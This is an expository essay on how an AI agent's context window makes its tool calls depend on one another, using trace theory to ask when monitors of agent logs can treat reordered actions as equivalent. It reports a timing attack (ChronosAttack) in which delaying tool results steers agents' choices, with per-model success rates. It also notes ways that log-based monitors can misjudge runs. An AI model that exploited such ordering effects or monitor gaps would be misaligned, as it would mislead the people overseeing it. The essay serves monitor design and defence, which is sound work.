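# How the context window makes an AI agent's actions depend on one another

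## Agents, contexts and the rule for swapping two actions

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions. The model writes a request such as "read this file" or "send this message", the surrounding software carries it out, and the model receives the result before writing the next request. Developers keep logs of these runs, and a monitor (a person, an ordinary program or another model) reads the logs and judges whether the agent behaved acceptably. Only part of the order of events in a log matters to that judgement, and the rest is an accident of timing. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have separated the two in concurrent programs (programs whose parts run at the same time) with a relation that lists which pairs of actions may be swapped. Such a relation is harder to write down for agents because the model picks each action after reading the results of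 earlier ones, so two actions that touch different files can still depend on each other.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The software first assembles a text from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the agent's permissions, the working directory and the user's request. It sends this text to the model, which replies with a final answer or a tool call, such as a shell command that lists a directory. The software runs any tool call, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which can then take the output into account. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls.

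The context is the text that the model receives on each call, and a decision is one call in which the model reads the context and produces an action, a message or an answer. Codex sends the full context with every request, and the server does not rely on anything stored from the previous one. An earlier result can therefore affect a later decision only through the context or through something the agent left outside it, such as a file that it opens again.

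Normally the old context is an exact prefix of the new one. OpenAI keeps it that way so the server can reuse its computation for the unchanged beginning, but this also means that a result stays in the context for every later decision. The exception is compaction, which is needed because a model can take in only a limited amount of text in one call (its context window). When a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. One of those items is encrypted, so a monitor that reads the list cannot tell exactly what remains of the earlier results.

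Running a tool and showing its result to the model are separate events. In *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, Fu, Wang and colleagues present RAS-Eval, a framework that checks agent runs against written rules. It records a call event with the tool's name and arguments, records a return event with the result, and tracks the state of the environment. The return event may happen before delivery, which is when the software adds the result to the context. A result can therefore exist on disk for some time before the model can use it in a decision.

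A small example shows what the loop does to the context. A company asks an assistant to prepare a report on one of its suppliers. During the run the assistant

- (a) reads prices.csv,
- (b) reads salaries.csv, a confidential file, and
- (c) sends a message to an address outside the company.

Suppose the model chooses each action separately, and each result enters the context before the next choice. If the order is a, b, c, the model chooses to read the prices with only the instructions in its context, chooses to read the salaries with the instructions and prices in its context, and writes the message with both files there. If the order is c, a, b, it writes the message with neither file in its context.

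### Why the order of a log can be arbitrary

Most tools for checking agents treat a run as a sequence. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents follow prescribed procedures, defines a run as a finite list of calls, each with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position number. These numbers put every pair of calls in order. Sometimes the order reflects a real constraint, as when the assistant could not have quoted a price before it opened the price list, but sometimes it only records which of two unrelated operations finished first.

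Parallel tool calls are the most obvious source of such accidents. According to Anthropic's description of its software for building agents, one model response may contain several tool calls, and the software returns the results together for the model's next decision. *W&D* (2026), a study of research agents that make many calls at once, represents the results of one step as an unordered set. Listing them in a log, however, puts them in an order. Five parallel calls can finish in 120 different orders, depending on networks and disks.

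Configuration determines whether the calls run concurrently. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, runs all the tool calls in a response concurrently by default. OpenHands, another toolkit, runs them one after the other by default. It labels concurrent execution experimental because tools that share state can then produce race conditions, where the outcome depends on which call reaches the shared state first. The same model response can therefore produce differently ordered logs in two toolkits.

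Several agents working at once add a further source. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, describes the general case: independent processes share a processor, and the scheduler decides whose step comes next, so one program can show many orders of events across its runs. Agents that share a machine, or that queue for the same model, are in that position. If they run on different machines, somebody has to merge their records, usually by timestamp, and two clocks that differ by a second can place the receipt of a message before its sending. (The happens-before order, which uses each agent's own sequence and the fact that sending precedes receipt, avoids that particular error.)

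If a monitor accepts one log and rejects another that differs only in this kind of accidental ordering, its verdict depends partly on disk speed. An operator could change the verdict by changing a concurrency setting. The risk is greater when the monitor is itself a language model. Fu and colleagues cite studies in which rewording or reformatting the material changed such models' judgements. Reordering is a different kind of change, but it also gives the model a different text, so the verdict may also change.

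Leucker's remedy is a monitor that returns the same verdict for every order equivalent to the one it observed, which requires a definition of "equivalent".

### The swap rule

The definition predates the problem and comes from *Commutation and Rearrangements* (Cartier and Foata, 2006), an electronic re-edition of a 1969 French monograph. Cartier and Foata wanted to count rearrangements of letters when only some pairs of letters commute. They start from a set of letters and a list of pairs of distinct letters that commute. Two words are adjacent if swapping two neighbouring letters that form a listed pair turns one word into the other. Two words are equivalent if they are equal or if a series of such swaps turns one into the other.

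In *Introduction to Trace Theory*, Mazurkiewicz uses the same construction for concurrent systems and dates the theory's formulation to 1977. He objected to the usual practice at the time of describing concurrent actions as a non-deterministic choice among sequences. That description does not distinguish a choice between actions that exclude each other from a case where both actions happen and nobody knows, or needs to know, which came first. Database designers need this distinction because they must let transactions run together when they do not interfere and keep them apart when they conflict.

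In present-day notation, let Σ be the set of actions.

- An independence relation I is a set of pairs from Σ that is symmetric (if x is independent of y, then y is independent of x) and irreflexive (no action is independent of itself).
- The dependence relation D contains all the remaining pairs, including each action paired with itself.
- The swap rule allows u x y v to become u y x v whenever x and y are independent, whatever sequences u and v stand before and after them.
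- Two orders are equivalent if some number of swaps turns one into the other.

Mazurkiewicz calls a whole class of equivalent orders a trace. This can be confusing because people who study agents use "trace" to mean a single recorded run, which is what a log contains.

The three actions of the supplier report can occur in six orders: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba. The independence relation determines how many of these count as different. *Finite products in commutative monoids* (2026) uses the case where only a and b are independent as its smallest example, and notes that abc is then equivalent to bac, but acb is not equivalent to cab. The other equivalences can be worked out by hand by applying the swap rule to all six orders.

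| Independent pairs | Classes of equivalent orders | Number |
|---|---|---|
| none | abc; acb; bac; bca; cab; cba | 6 |
| a and b | abc = bac; cab = cba; acb; bca | 4 |
| a and b, a and c | abc = bac = bca; acb = cab = cba | 2 |
| all | abc = acb = bac = bca = cab = cba | 1 |

The second row shows why the rule allows only neighbouring actions to be swapped. In acb, the actions a and b are independent, but c is between them and cannot be swapped with either, so no other order is equivalent to acb. When each action occurs once, there is one class for each way of choosing which action comes first in every dependent pair, provided the choices are not circular. One dependent pair gives two classes and two pairs give four. Three pairs would give eight, but two of those eight are circular (a before b before c before a, and its reverse), which leaves six.

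*Introduction to probabilistic concurrent systems* (2021) describes the two extremes in general terms. If no two actions commute, the theory reduces to ordinary sequences. A monitor would then treat every difference in order as meaningful, even one caused by an accident of timing. If all actions commute, the only information in a sequence is how often each action occurred. The monitor would then have only a tally, which would show that the assistant opened the salary file and wrote to an outsider, but not which it did first.

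Between the extremes, each class defines a partial order, which leaves some pairs of events unordered. Mazurkiewicz explains this with a group of observers who watch the same process and each see the events in a single sequence. If two observers report a pair of events in opposite orders, the difference comes from their viewpoints, and the process did not order that pair. Only the ordering that all possible observers agree on belongs to the process. For the class that contains abc and bac, they agree that a and b both came before c but disagree about the order of a and b. For acb, which is alone in the second row, they all put a before c and c before b, and therefore a before b, even though a and b are independent.

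This partial order can be found from a single log, without listing the equivalent orders, whose number grows very fast. One draws an arrow from each event to every later event that depends on it, then follows the arrows. Mazurkiewicz proves that this gives the same partial order as comparing all the equivalent orders. He also proves that it can be assembled from separate histories, in which each part of a system records only its own events and shared events link the histories. He compares this to the way historians date events in distant places. To test whether two logs are equivalent, Leucker takes each group of mutually dependent actions, erases all other actions from both logs, and checks whether the same sequence remains. If only a and b are independent, erasing b from acb leaves ac and erasing b from cab leaves ca, so these two orders are not equivalent.

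Leucker calls a set of runs trace closed if it contains either all or none of the runs in each class. The runs that a monitor's rule accepts should form a trace-closed set, since otherwise a swap that the independence relation permits can change the verdict. He builds his monitors from a logic in which every formula describes a trace-closed set. They return "correct" or "incorrect" if the events so far are enough to decide, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

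The guarantee depends on the independence relation being correct. Leucker treats independence as a static property of actions that someone specifies before the run, so the choice of labels matters. An action's label has to include at least the file. If it is only the tool's name, the two reads in the supplier report have the same label, and a monitor cannot distinguish the price list from the salaries.

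### Three actions that commute in the environment

For ordinary programs, the relation is usually based on interference. *Resourceful Traces for Commuting Processes* (2025) gives the standard example of two actions that write to the same memory location. The same idea applies to tools. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tool call as a function that takes the arguments and the current state of the environment and returns feedback and a new state. Two calls x and y are environment independent in a state s if, starting from s, each call returns the same feedback and the final state is the same whether x or y runs first.

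By this standard, every pair of actions in the supplier report commutes, so the six possible orders form a single class. Reading either prices.csv or salaries.csv changes nothing that the other two actions use, and sending the message adds an item to a mailbox without changing either file.

The outcome of the test depends on what counts as part of the state and on the starting state. If the file system records when anyone last opened a file, and the comparison includes that record, even two reads of the same file can fail the test. Two payments from an account commute if the balance covers both, but not if it covers only one, so a static relation must list them as dependent or sometimes be wrong.

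A log may also lack the facts needed for the comparison. Fu and colleagues describe an agent that runs a script named audit.py while editing documents. The script secretly creates a directory, and a later cleanup step deletes it. If the cleanup had run first, the directory would still exist at the end, so the two calls do not commute. The log shows no connection between them, so only someone who watched the environment during the run could know this.

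Existing work on agents mostly relies on relations of this kind. *TraceAegis* (2025), an anomaly detector for agents, arranges tools in levels and assumes that tools on the same level can swap "without altering the outcome". *ParaAgent* (2026), which studies agents that act in parallel, has a language model sort pairs of tools into categories. In one category, the later tool needs a resource or state that the earlier tool created or changed, much as in the environment test. Another goes further and covers pairs where the later tool has a required argument, such as an identifier or a file path, that is available only from the earlier tool's output. Two weaker categories cover pairs that often appear in a certain order without needing it, and pairs with no dependency.

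The second of these categories does include information that passes through the model, since the model has to copy the identifier from one call into the next. But the judging model is given the tools' names, descriptions and required arguments, not the run in which the agent used them. A tool that sends messages needs an address and some text, and neither has to come from a salary file, so the judging model would most likely classify reading salaries.csv and sending a message as separable. That is a sensible answer for somebody who wants to save time by running tools together.

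Environment independence is a poor swapping rule for a monitor that guards the salaries. Suppose the company forbids any outside message (c) once the assistant has read salaries.csv (b). RAS-Eval's rule language can express this directly, using its operator for "at some earlier point". The company's rule rejects abc, bac and bca and accepts acb, cab and cba. Under environment independence, all six orders are equivalent, so the rule is not trace closed and Leucker's logic could not state it. Leucker also describes earlier work in which the monitor generates the equivalent orders of a run and reports a failure if any of them breaks the rule. That monitor would report cab, even though the message was sent before the assistant opened the salary file.

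The company has a good reason for its rule. Suppose the message asks the supplier whether 4,200 would be acceptable, and its wording is identical in both orders. If the assistant sent it before reading salaries.csv, the figure cannot have come from that read. If the assistant read the file first, every salary was in the context when the model wrote the number, and 4,200 may be one of them. A monitor can distinguish these cases from the order of b and c, but not from the files, the mailbox or the message.

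The environment test misses this because it holds the arguments fixed and checks only whether the same message leaves the mailbox in the same state. Leucker's own account of independence is stricter. If two actions are independent, seeing one order implies that the other was also possible. For an agent, the other order is possible only if the model would also have written that message without the salaries in its context, which inspecting the file system cannot establish. The position numbers in a log do not establish it either. If the model had requested the read and the message in a single response, it would have written the message before any salary reached the context, but a log that listed the read (b) first would wrongly suggest that the message depended on it.

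Once the context counts, it is not obvious which actions to treat as dependent. The company's rule requires only b and c to be dependent, which gives the two classes in the third row of the table. But the prices were also in the context when the model wrote the message, and 4,200 could just as well be a price. If both reads affect the message, there are four classes. The model may even have opened the salary file because of something in the price list, in which case a and b are also dependent and all six orders differ.

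One way to stop earlier is to ask whether a result made any difference. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what an agent's outputs rest on, distinguishes using a document from depending on it. If a document was in the context but rerunning the agent proves that it didn't change a call's arguments, the agent only used it. On that reading, b and c could be swapped in any run where the assistant would have written the same message without the salaries. A monitor that protects confidential data might still refuse the swap, because the assistant had the salaries in its context when it wrote to an outsider.

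## Why a single context puts an agent's decisions in order

If the mere presence of the salaries in the context is enough to refuse a swap, the same reason applies to every result the assistant has seen, and the independence relation may have no pairs left in it. No published work on agent monitors appears to set out this argument, but its premises are familiar from descriptions of agents:

1. Every decision reads the whole context.
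2. The software writes every result into the context.
3. Two steps conflict when one of them writes something that the other reads.

A step here is a decision together with the tool call and result that follow from it. Any two steps of one agent conflict, because the earlier one added its result to the context that the later one read. All the steps are therefore mutually dependent, which is the extreme case where no two actions commute. *Ergodic properties of concurrent systems* (2025) places ordinary Markov chains, in which one random step follows another, at the same extreme.

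### Testing the premises

The first premise describes most agents well. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) contrasts a language model with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads one symbol at a time, whereas a language model acts on its entire context at each step. Developers therefore pay to process the same text repeatedly. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on office and financial tasks with an opening prompt of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), most of it descriptions of tools. An average task took 11 rounds of tool calls and therefore 12 model calls. Each model call received the whole history again, so the opening prompt alone came to about 360,000 tokens per task.

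An agent's model does the same job as a scheduler in the theory of probabilistic systems. *Confluence Reduction for Probabilistic Systems (extended version)* (2010) defines a scheduler as a function that takes the whole path of a run so far and returns probabilities for the next transition. The context is the model's record of the path of the agent's run.

That record can have gaps. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolMaker, a system that turns published research code into tools for other agents. One agent installs the code, and a second explores it in the same environment. The second agent starts again from the original instructions, to keep installation messages from filling its context. The installation can affect its decisions through the installed files but not through those messages. When ToolMaker later tests and repairs the code it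 has written, it returns to an earlier point in the history before each new attempt and adds only summaries of the failed attempts. The first and second premises both hold within a stage of this system but fail between stages.

The third premise is the usual test for ordinary programs. It is cautious because it is based on which steps read or wrote which data, not on whether the data made a difference. If the price list has no bearing on the next choice, the model may be as likely to pick the same action as it would be without the list, in which case the write and the read overlap without interfering.

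### Four events in a tool call

The argument also treats each step as an indivisible event. Wölflein and colleagues describe a run in more detail, dividing its state into the conversation history and the environment. A model call reads and writes only the history, adding a message to it, while a tool reads or changes only the environment and produces an observation. The two parts are connected only when the software appends the call and the observation to the history.

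This suggests splitting a call into four events: the model's decision, the tool's execution, the result's return to the software, and its delivery to the context. The table applies the swap rule to neighbouring events of one agent, where x and y are different calls.

| Neighbouring events | Can they swap? |
|---|---|
| Execution of x, execution of y | Yes, if x and y are environment independent |
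| Return of x, execution of y | Yes, unless the software uses the result of x to decide whether to run y |
| Execution or return of x, a decision about something else | Yes, because the decision reads only the context |
| Delivery of x, delivery of y | Only if the context comes out the same, or the model treats both versions alike |
| Delivery of x, a decision | Not in general, because the swap changes what the decision reads |
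| Two decisions | Not in general, because the later one reads the text of the earlier one |

In the simplest agent loop, these permissions make no difference. The log contains the decision, execution, return and delivery of call a, followed by the same four events for call b. The two executions may be environment independent, but the delivery of a and the decision to make call b lie between them and cannot be moved. The executions therefore never become adjacent, and the swap rule never applies to them.

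The permissions matter when the software lets calls overlap. Some agents start a slow tool and keep working while it runs. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) counts this among several kinds of concurrency that developers have so far handled separately. Suppose an agent starts a test suite that runs for ten minutes and makes six decisions in the meantime. Those decisions commute with the execution and return of the tests, but not with the delivery of the results. If the tests finish after the second decision but the software delivers the failures only after the sixth, a log that records returns but not deliveries makes it look as if the agent ignored the failures four times.

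### Several calls in one turn

Parallel calls are the most common kind of overlap. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a developer can switch them off, which limits the model to at most one call per turn. Anthropic offers a similar switch. Either setting returns an agent to the simple loop.

When parallel calls are enabled, the software runs both a and b before it prompts the model again. Each call executes and then returns, so these four events can occur in six orders, which are all equivalent if the calls are environment independent. For five calls there are 10!/2⁵, or 113,400, possible orders, of which only 120 could be distinguished from a log of finishing times alone.

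When a model writes two calls before either result is in the context, the second can still depend on the wording of the first, because the model produces text one token at a time, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. For example, an assistant that has just requested prices.csv may go on to request salaries.csv because the two names look alike, but the contents of prices.csv cannot have influenced the second request.

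The two calls can still depend on each other in the environment. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* described the calls in one turn as unordered and stated that Claude, Anthropic's model, does not assume that one has finished before another. It also said that Claude might occasionally ask to create a resource and update it in the same turn. The current version leaves the order of execution to the developer and recommends considering sequential execution for tools with side effects or shared state. For tools that operate a computer screen or a browser, it requires the software to run the calls in the order listed and stop at the first failure. If Claude requests a click and then typing, for example, the text goes to the wrong place when the typing runs first.

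If the software stops at the first failure, whether b runs depends on the result of a. This dependence comes from the software checking that result, not from the model's context. Anthropic asks developers to return an error message even for a skipped call, so a monitor cannot treat a result for b as proof that b ran.

Each result carries an identifier that matches it to its call, so the order of the results in the context may vary. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* allows developers to append results as they complete, although another sentence on the page asks for the order of the original requests. On OpenAI's user forum, a reply under *Should parallel function calling results be returned in the same order* holds that results may be out of order as long as they arrive in the same request, but this is a user's answer and not official documentation. If the software appends results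 as they finish, an accident of timing becomes part of the text that the model reads next. Sorting the results into the order of the calls before delivery removes that route, and the returns then commute without any assumption about the model. (Experiments have measured how much the order of the same material affects a model's next output.)

The model partly chooses how to divide its calls into turns. Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) notes that a model may make calls one at a time even when it could have made them together. The way earlier results were returned can affect this choice. Anthropic warns that when Claude makes several calls in one turn, returning each result in a separate message leads it to avoid parallel calls for the rest of the conversation. The results are the same as they would be in a single message.

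A log with both reads in one turn therefore contains one decision, while a log with the reads in two turns contains two, so one is not a reordering of the other. A monitor that keeps only the list of calls may treat the logs as the same run, even though in the two-turn run the assistant chose to open the salary file after seeing the prices.

### Agents with several streams of text

So far each agent has had one text that grows at the end. Newer designs give a single model several texts that grow at once. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, train models to read and write in parallel streams, for example one for the user's words, one for the model's reasoning and one for its answer. The model produces a token for every output stream in the same pass. Their formula for the probability of the whole output is a product over streams h and positions t:

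∏ₕ ∏ₜ P(token t of stream h | all tokens of all streams before position t)

The model does not condition tokens at the same position on each other. With five output streams, a log could list the five tokens at one position in any of 120 orders without changing anything. Tokens at different positions remain in order, so the result is a sequence of rows with no order inside each row. This is completely true when the model generates text, but in training, Su and colleagues accept a small leak between streams at the same position because it lets them use faster software.

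Tool calls are harder to put in order because each takes up many tokens. Suppose one stream writes a request in rows 1 to 6 and another stream writes a different one in rows 4 to 9. The start of the second request can depend on rows 1 to 3 of the first, and the end of the first, in rows 5 and 6, can depend on the start of the second, so each call may affect the other. An arrow from one whole call to the other can't represent this, so a monitor would have to divide the calls into smaller events or treat the pair as one joint event.

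Su and colleagues contrast their design with parallel reasoning in which several branches start from the same text and none has the others' output in its context. Until the software rejoins such branches, the order of events in one relative to events in another doesn't affect the result, provided the branches don't interfere with each other in the environment.

AsyncLLM, the system of Yakushev and colleagues, allows arrangements between these extremes. Each concurrent part of the agent writes to its own block of memory and reads a chosen list of blocks, called its view. In one example, a "thinker" works on a problem while a "writer" summarises its progress for the user. The writer can read the thinker's block, but the thinker cannot read the writer's. If the user received an odd summary, the thinker's later reasoning cannot have been a response to it, even if the log lists the summary first.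 The first premise of the collapse argument fails here because no part of the agent needs to read everything. A monitor that has the views can be used to identify where it fails.

Yakushev and colleagues report that when two parts read each other's blocks while both are writing, the resulting memory "is not equivalent to any sequential inference". So feeding the finished text back through the model, in any order, would not recreate what the model had in memory at each decision. A log of such an agent needs to record each part's view of the blocks and the timing of the updates, as well as the text.

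Theorists who study separate processes often exclude runs in which one process's decision depends on another's execution history. *Late Weak Bisimulation for Markov Automata* (2012) does this by using only "distributed" schedulers. Isolated branches satisfy that restriction, but results that rely on it do not carry over to streams that can read each other's output.

### The probability of a reordered log

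Two whole steps, each with its own decision, can also trade places in some runs. The condition follows from the probability of a log. Let h be the history before two calls a and b, and let o_a and o_b be their results. If the model chooses a, receives o_a and then chooses b, this part of the log has the probability

P(a | h) · E(o_a) · P(b | h, a, o_a) · E(o_b)

where P stands for the model's choices and E for the environment's responses. Assume that a and b are environment independent, and that this also covers any randomness in the tools. The E terms are then the same in either order and cancel out. The log and its reordered version have equal probability, however they continue, if two conditions hold:

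1. P(a | h) · P(b | h, a, o_a) = P(b | h) · P(a | h, b, o_b).
2. Every later decision has the same probability after "a, o_a, b, o_b" as after "b, o_b, a, o_a".

This is a derivation from the definitions, not an established rule for agent logs. It has a close relative in Abbes (2015), in *Dynamics of Asynchronous Systems*, a mathematical treatment of systems whose actions partly commute. Abbes requires the probability of doing x and then y from a state α to equal the probability of x from α, multiplied by the probability of y from the state that x leads to. If ab and ba are two ways of writing the same class, both must give the same number, which is the form of condition 1. (Abbes's probabilities belong to classes of equivalent orders, while a model's belong to individual choices, so the correspondence is one of form.)

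Abbes does not need condition 2, because in those systems ab and ba lead to the same state. When an agent takes the two actions in a different order, the environment ends up the same, but the text in the context is different. The model's internal memory then differs too. Yakushev and colleagues describe a type of layer, common in current open-weight models, that keeps a fixed-size memory S and replaces it with S·A + B at each token, where A and B depend on the token. Processing token 1 and then token 2 gives S·A₁·A₂ + B₁·A₂ + B₂. The reverse order gives S·A₂·A₁ + B₂·A₁ + B₁, which is generally a different matrix. Experiments are needed to determine whether this difference changes what the model does next.

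These invented numbers for the supplier report illustrate condition 1. With only its instructions in the context, the assistant opens prices.csv next with probability 0.5 and salaries.csv with probability 0.1. After reading in prices.csv that labour costs are in salaries.csv, it opens salaries.csv with probability 0.8. If it opens salaries.csv first, it then opens prices.csv with probability 0.9.

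- Prices first: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- Salaries first: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The reads are environment independent, but the first order is more than four times as likely as the second. If a monitor swaps the reads, it displays a run that the assistant would rarely have produced. That run also looks more incriminating, because the assistant seems to have gone straight to a confidential file when it was following a pointer in the price list.

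Leucker's requirement that the other order also be possible does not exclude this swap. A language model usually gives at least a small probability to almost any text, so nearly every order is strictly possible. For agents, it is more useful to compare probabilities.

Condition 1 can hold even when each decision affects the other. Dividing both sides by P(a | h) · P(b | h) shows that each call must multiply the probability of the other by the same factor. In the example the factors are 8 and 1.8, so condition 1 fails. Suppose instead that the assistant has instructions to open both files and no preference about the order. It opens each file first with probability 0.5 and then opens the other with certainty. Each call doubles the probability of the other, both orders have probability 0.5, and condition 1 holds.

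Merging orders also changes which runs count as unusual. If a monitor treats the two orders in the first example as equivalent, the class they form has probability 0.49, the sum of their probabilities. *Introduction to probabilistic concurrent systems* points out that drawing actions at random, one after another, favours classes with more commuting elements. For example, if actions a and b are equally likely and commute, then after two draws aa and bb each have probability 1/4, while the class containing ab and ba has probability 1/2. The designer of a monitor that flags rare behaviour would need to choose between flagging rare orders and flagging rare classes.

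We can't expect exact equality from a real model, so a monitor would have to allow some tolerance. But small differences compound over a series of swaps. If each permitted swap can raise the probability of the log by up to 10 per cent, ten swaps can raise it by a factor of about 2.6. The monitor would then count the first and last logs as equivalent, even though it would have found them different if it had compared them directly. Two calls can also meet the conditions after one history and fail them after another, so a fixed list of independent pairs is safe only if each pair meets the conditions after every history in which the two calls can occur.

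### Exposure and influence

The collapse argument conflates two relations between a result and a later decision. The decision was exposed to the result if the result was in the context when the model made the decision, whether or not the result mattered. The result influenced the decision if removing or changing the result would change the decision's probabilities.

In the numerical example, opening the price list raised the probability of opening the salaries from 0.1 to 0.8. Some of that increase may come from making the call, regardless of what the file contained. Suppose the assistant would open the salaries with probability 0.2 after opening an empty prices.csv. Making the call would then account for the increase from 0.1 to 0.2, and the contents would account for the increase from 0.2 to 0.8. In the example where the assistant had instructions to open both files, the contents of the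 first file don't influence the choice to open the second.

A result can influence a decision through the context only if the decision was exposed to it. Some conflicts in the environment involve neither influence nor exposure. For example, when a model creates a file and updates it in one turn, the second call depends on the first, even though the decision to make it was not exposed to the first call's result. A monitor would therefore check for influence or exposure in addition to running the environment test. The table lists the dependent pairs in the supplier report, assuming that only the salaries influenced a later decision, which was the decision to send the message.

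| What makes a pair dependent | Each action in its own turn | Both reads in one turn, then the message |
|---|---|---|
| Environment only | none | none |
| Environment or influence | b and c | b and c |
| Environment or exposure | all three pairs | a and c, b and c |
| Position in the log | all three pairs | all three pairs |

In the middle column, exposure gives the same answer as a total order. This is the case in the collapse argument, where the agent makes one call at a time, receives every result before its next decision, and has nothing removed from its context. Exposure leaves some pairs unordered only when calls share a turn, tools run in the background, the software resets the context, or parts of the agent have different views. Influence can leave pairs unordered even in this simple loop.

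The probability conditions do not fit neatly into the table because they also depend on habit. An assistant that has to open both files might start with prices.csv nine times out of ten only because it comes first alphabetically. Neither file's contents influence the decision to open the other, yet the two orders have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A monitor should keep the two orders separate when judging how typical a run is, but it can merge them when checking only whether confidential data could have reached an outsider.

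A monitor can work out exposure from a log of turns, deliveries and any removal of text from the context. To establish influence, it has to compare the run with one in which the result was missing or different, so the log of a single run is not enough.

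## Whether the order of the same results changes the next decision

When an agent requests prices.csv and salaries.csv in one turn, it sees both results before its next decision, whichever comes first. If their order doesn't affect that decision, a monitor can treat the results as an unordered set. Otherwise, the agent's action can depend on which disk returned its file a few milliseconds sooner.

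### What order-insensitivity requires

Let h be the context before delivery, and let o₁, …, oₘ be the results that the software adds before the next decision D. That decision is order-insensitive if

P(D | h, o₁, o₂, …, oₘ) = P(D | h, o_π(1), o_π(2), …, o_π(m))

for every possible D and every rearrangement π. This covers one decision, and a safe swap of two deliveries needs the same equality for all later ones.

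Some ways of learning from evidence give the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in. For independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by one factor per piece, and the order of the factors does not affect the product. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from measured points. The Gaussian process reaches the same final state from a fixed set of observations in any order, but the language model's outcome can depend on the order.

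The order of results sometimes carries information, as when a search engine lists its best matches first. For those cases, the claim in *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning requires order independence is too strong. It fits parallel tool calls better, because their results usually arrive in an order that reflects only how long each call took.

A model can answer the same text differently each time, so a test has to compare how often it gives each answer over repeated runs. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) define decision noninterference as the condition that a detail unrelated to the content, such as the order of the evidence, leaves the distribution of verdicts on each case unchanged. Checking each case matters because an overall score can stay the same while individual answers change. When Guan and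 colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether two sentences meant the same and then swapped the sentences, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.67. But precision rose from 0.75 to 0.76 and recall fell from 0.61 to 0.60, so some individual answers must have changed.

Order can affect a decision in two ways. If all the results arrive before the model decides anything, order changes only where each result appears in the text. If the model makes a decision after each delivery, the context already contains what it wrote about the first result when the second arrives, and it may have acted on that first result too. In a log, the first case appears as delivery, delivery, decision, so the swap rule can apply to the neighbouring deliveries. The second appears as delivery, decision, delivery, decision, and the rule does not apply because the deliveries are not neighbours.

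The position of evidence can affect a model's beliefs even when the model makes no decisions in between. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests this by placing one short piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items, with the same neutral material around it in the same order. In four of the model configurations, including both modes of Qwen3, the evidence moved the model's stated belief further when it came first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that when the evidence was evenly balanced, models kept more of their prior belief if the supporting documents came before the opposing ones.

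### Three tool results in two orders

In *ChronosAttack*, Vashagh (2026) tested both kinds of delivery with the same material. An agent received three tool results and had to choose among three cloud-backup providers or three shipping partners. The imagined attacker wants the agent to choose candidate A but can only delay results, not change, add or remove them. In the backup task, a delay of 136 milliseconds changed the order from reliability, risk, cost to risk, cost, reliability. In the shipping task, 66 milliseconds was enough to swap the first two results. Vashagh prompted the model to use all the evidence jointly and not to treat arrival position as a sign of importance.

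The table gives the share of runs in which each model chose A, first in the natural order and then in the delayed order.

| Model and task | Results delivered one at a time | All results in one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, backup | 0% → 83.3% | 10% → 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shipping | 10% → 66.7% | 0% → 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, backup | 100% → 6.7% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, shipping | 100% → 80% | 60% → 90% |
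| DeepSeek V4 Flash, backup | 6.7% → 13.3% | 0% → 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, shipping | 13.3% → 20% | 0% → 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, backup | 46.7% → 93.3% | 0% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shipping | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The middle column shows results from 30 runs per order, in which the model made a provisional choice after each result and could revise it later. With the delay, GPT-5.6 Sol shifted strongly towards A in both tasks, Gemini shifted away from it, and DeepSeek changed little.

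The last column, with ten runs per order, directly tests whether neighbouring deliveries commute. They clearly do not for Claude in the backup task, where it chose A in none of the runs with one order and in all of them with the other. The delayed order is two swaps away from the natural one. A monitor that let each swap change a probability by 10 per cent would allow a factor of 1.21 over the two swaps, and the observed change is far larger.

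In the two columns, the intermediate decisions do not simply add to the effect of text order. Gemini's preference in the backup task collapsed only when the results came one at a time, so text order alone cannot explain it. DeepSeek looked stable when the results came one at a time but switched to A in half of the single-call runs. A developer who has tested a model under one form of delivery can't assume the result holds for the other.

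Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a further experiment with 15 runs per order, DeepSeek chose A in 33.3% of shipping runs in the natural order, compared with 13.3% for the same order in the main experiment. That gap is larger than either of DeepSeek's changes in the middle column. The further experiment also varied how many pairs of results were out of their natural order. GPT-5.6 Sol chose A in 86.7% of shipping runs with one pair reversed and 60% with two, so the number of reversed pairs does not reliably bound the effect.

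Vashagh identified the delayed orders using GPT-5.6 Sol, then used them unchanged on the other models. This selection may have inflated GPT-5.6 Sol's figures, and a model that showed only a small effect might respond more to a different order. The experiment also used only two tasks, both constructed for it, and each required a choice between competing candidates. The results show that order alone can decide such a choice, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

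### Models that authorise actions

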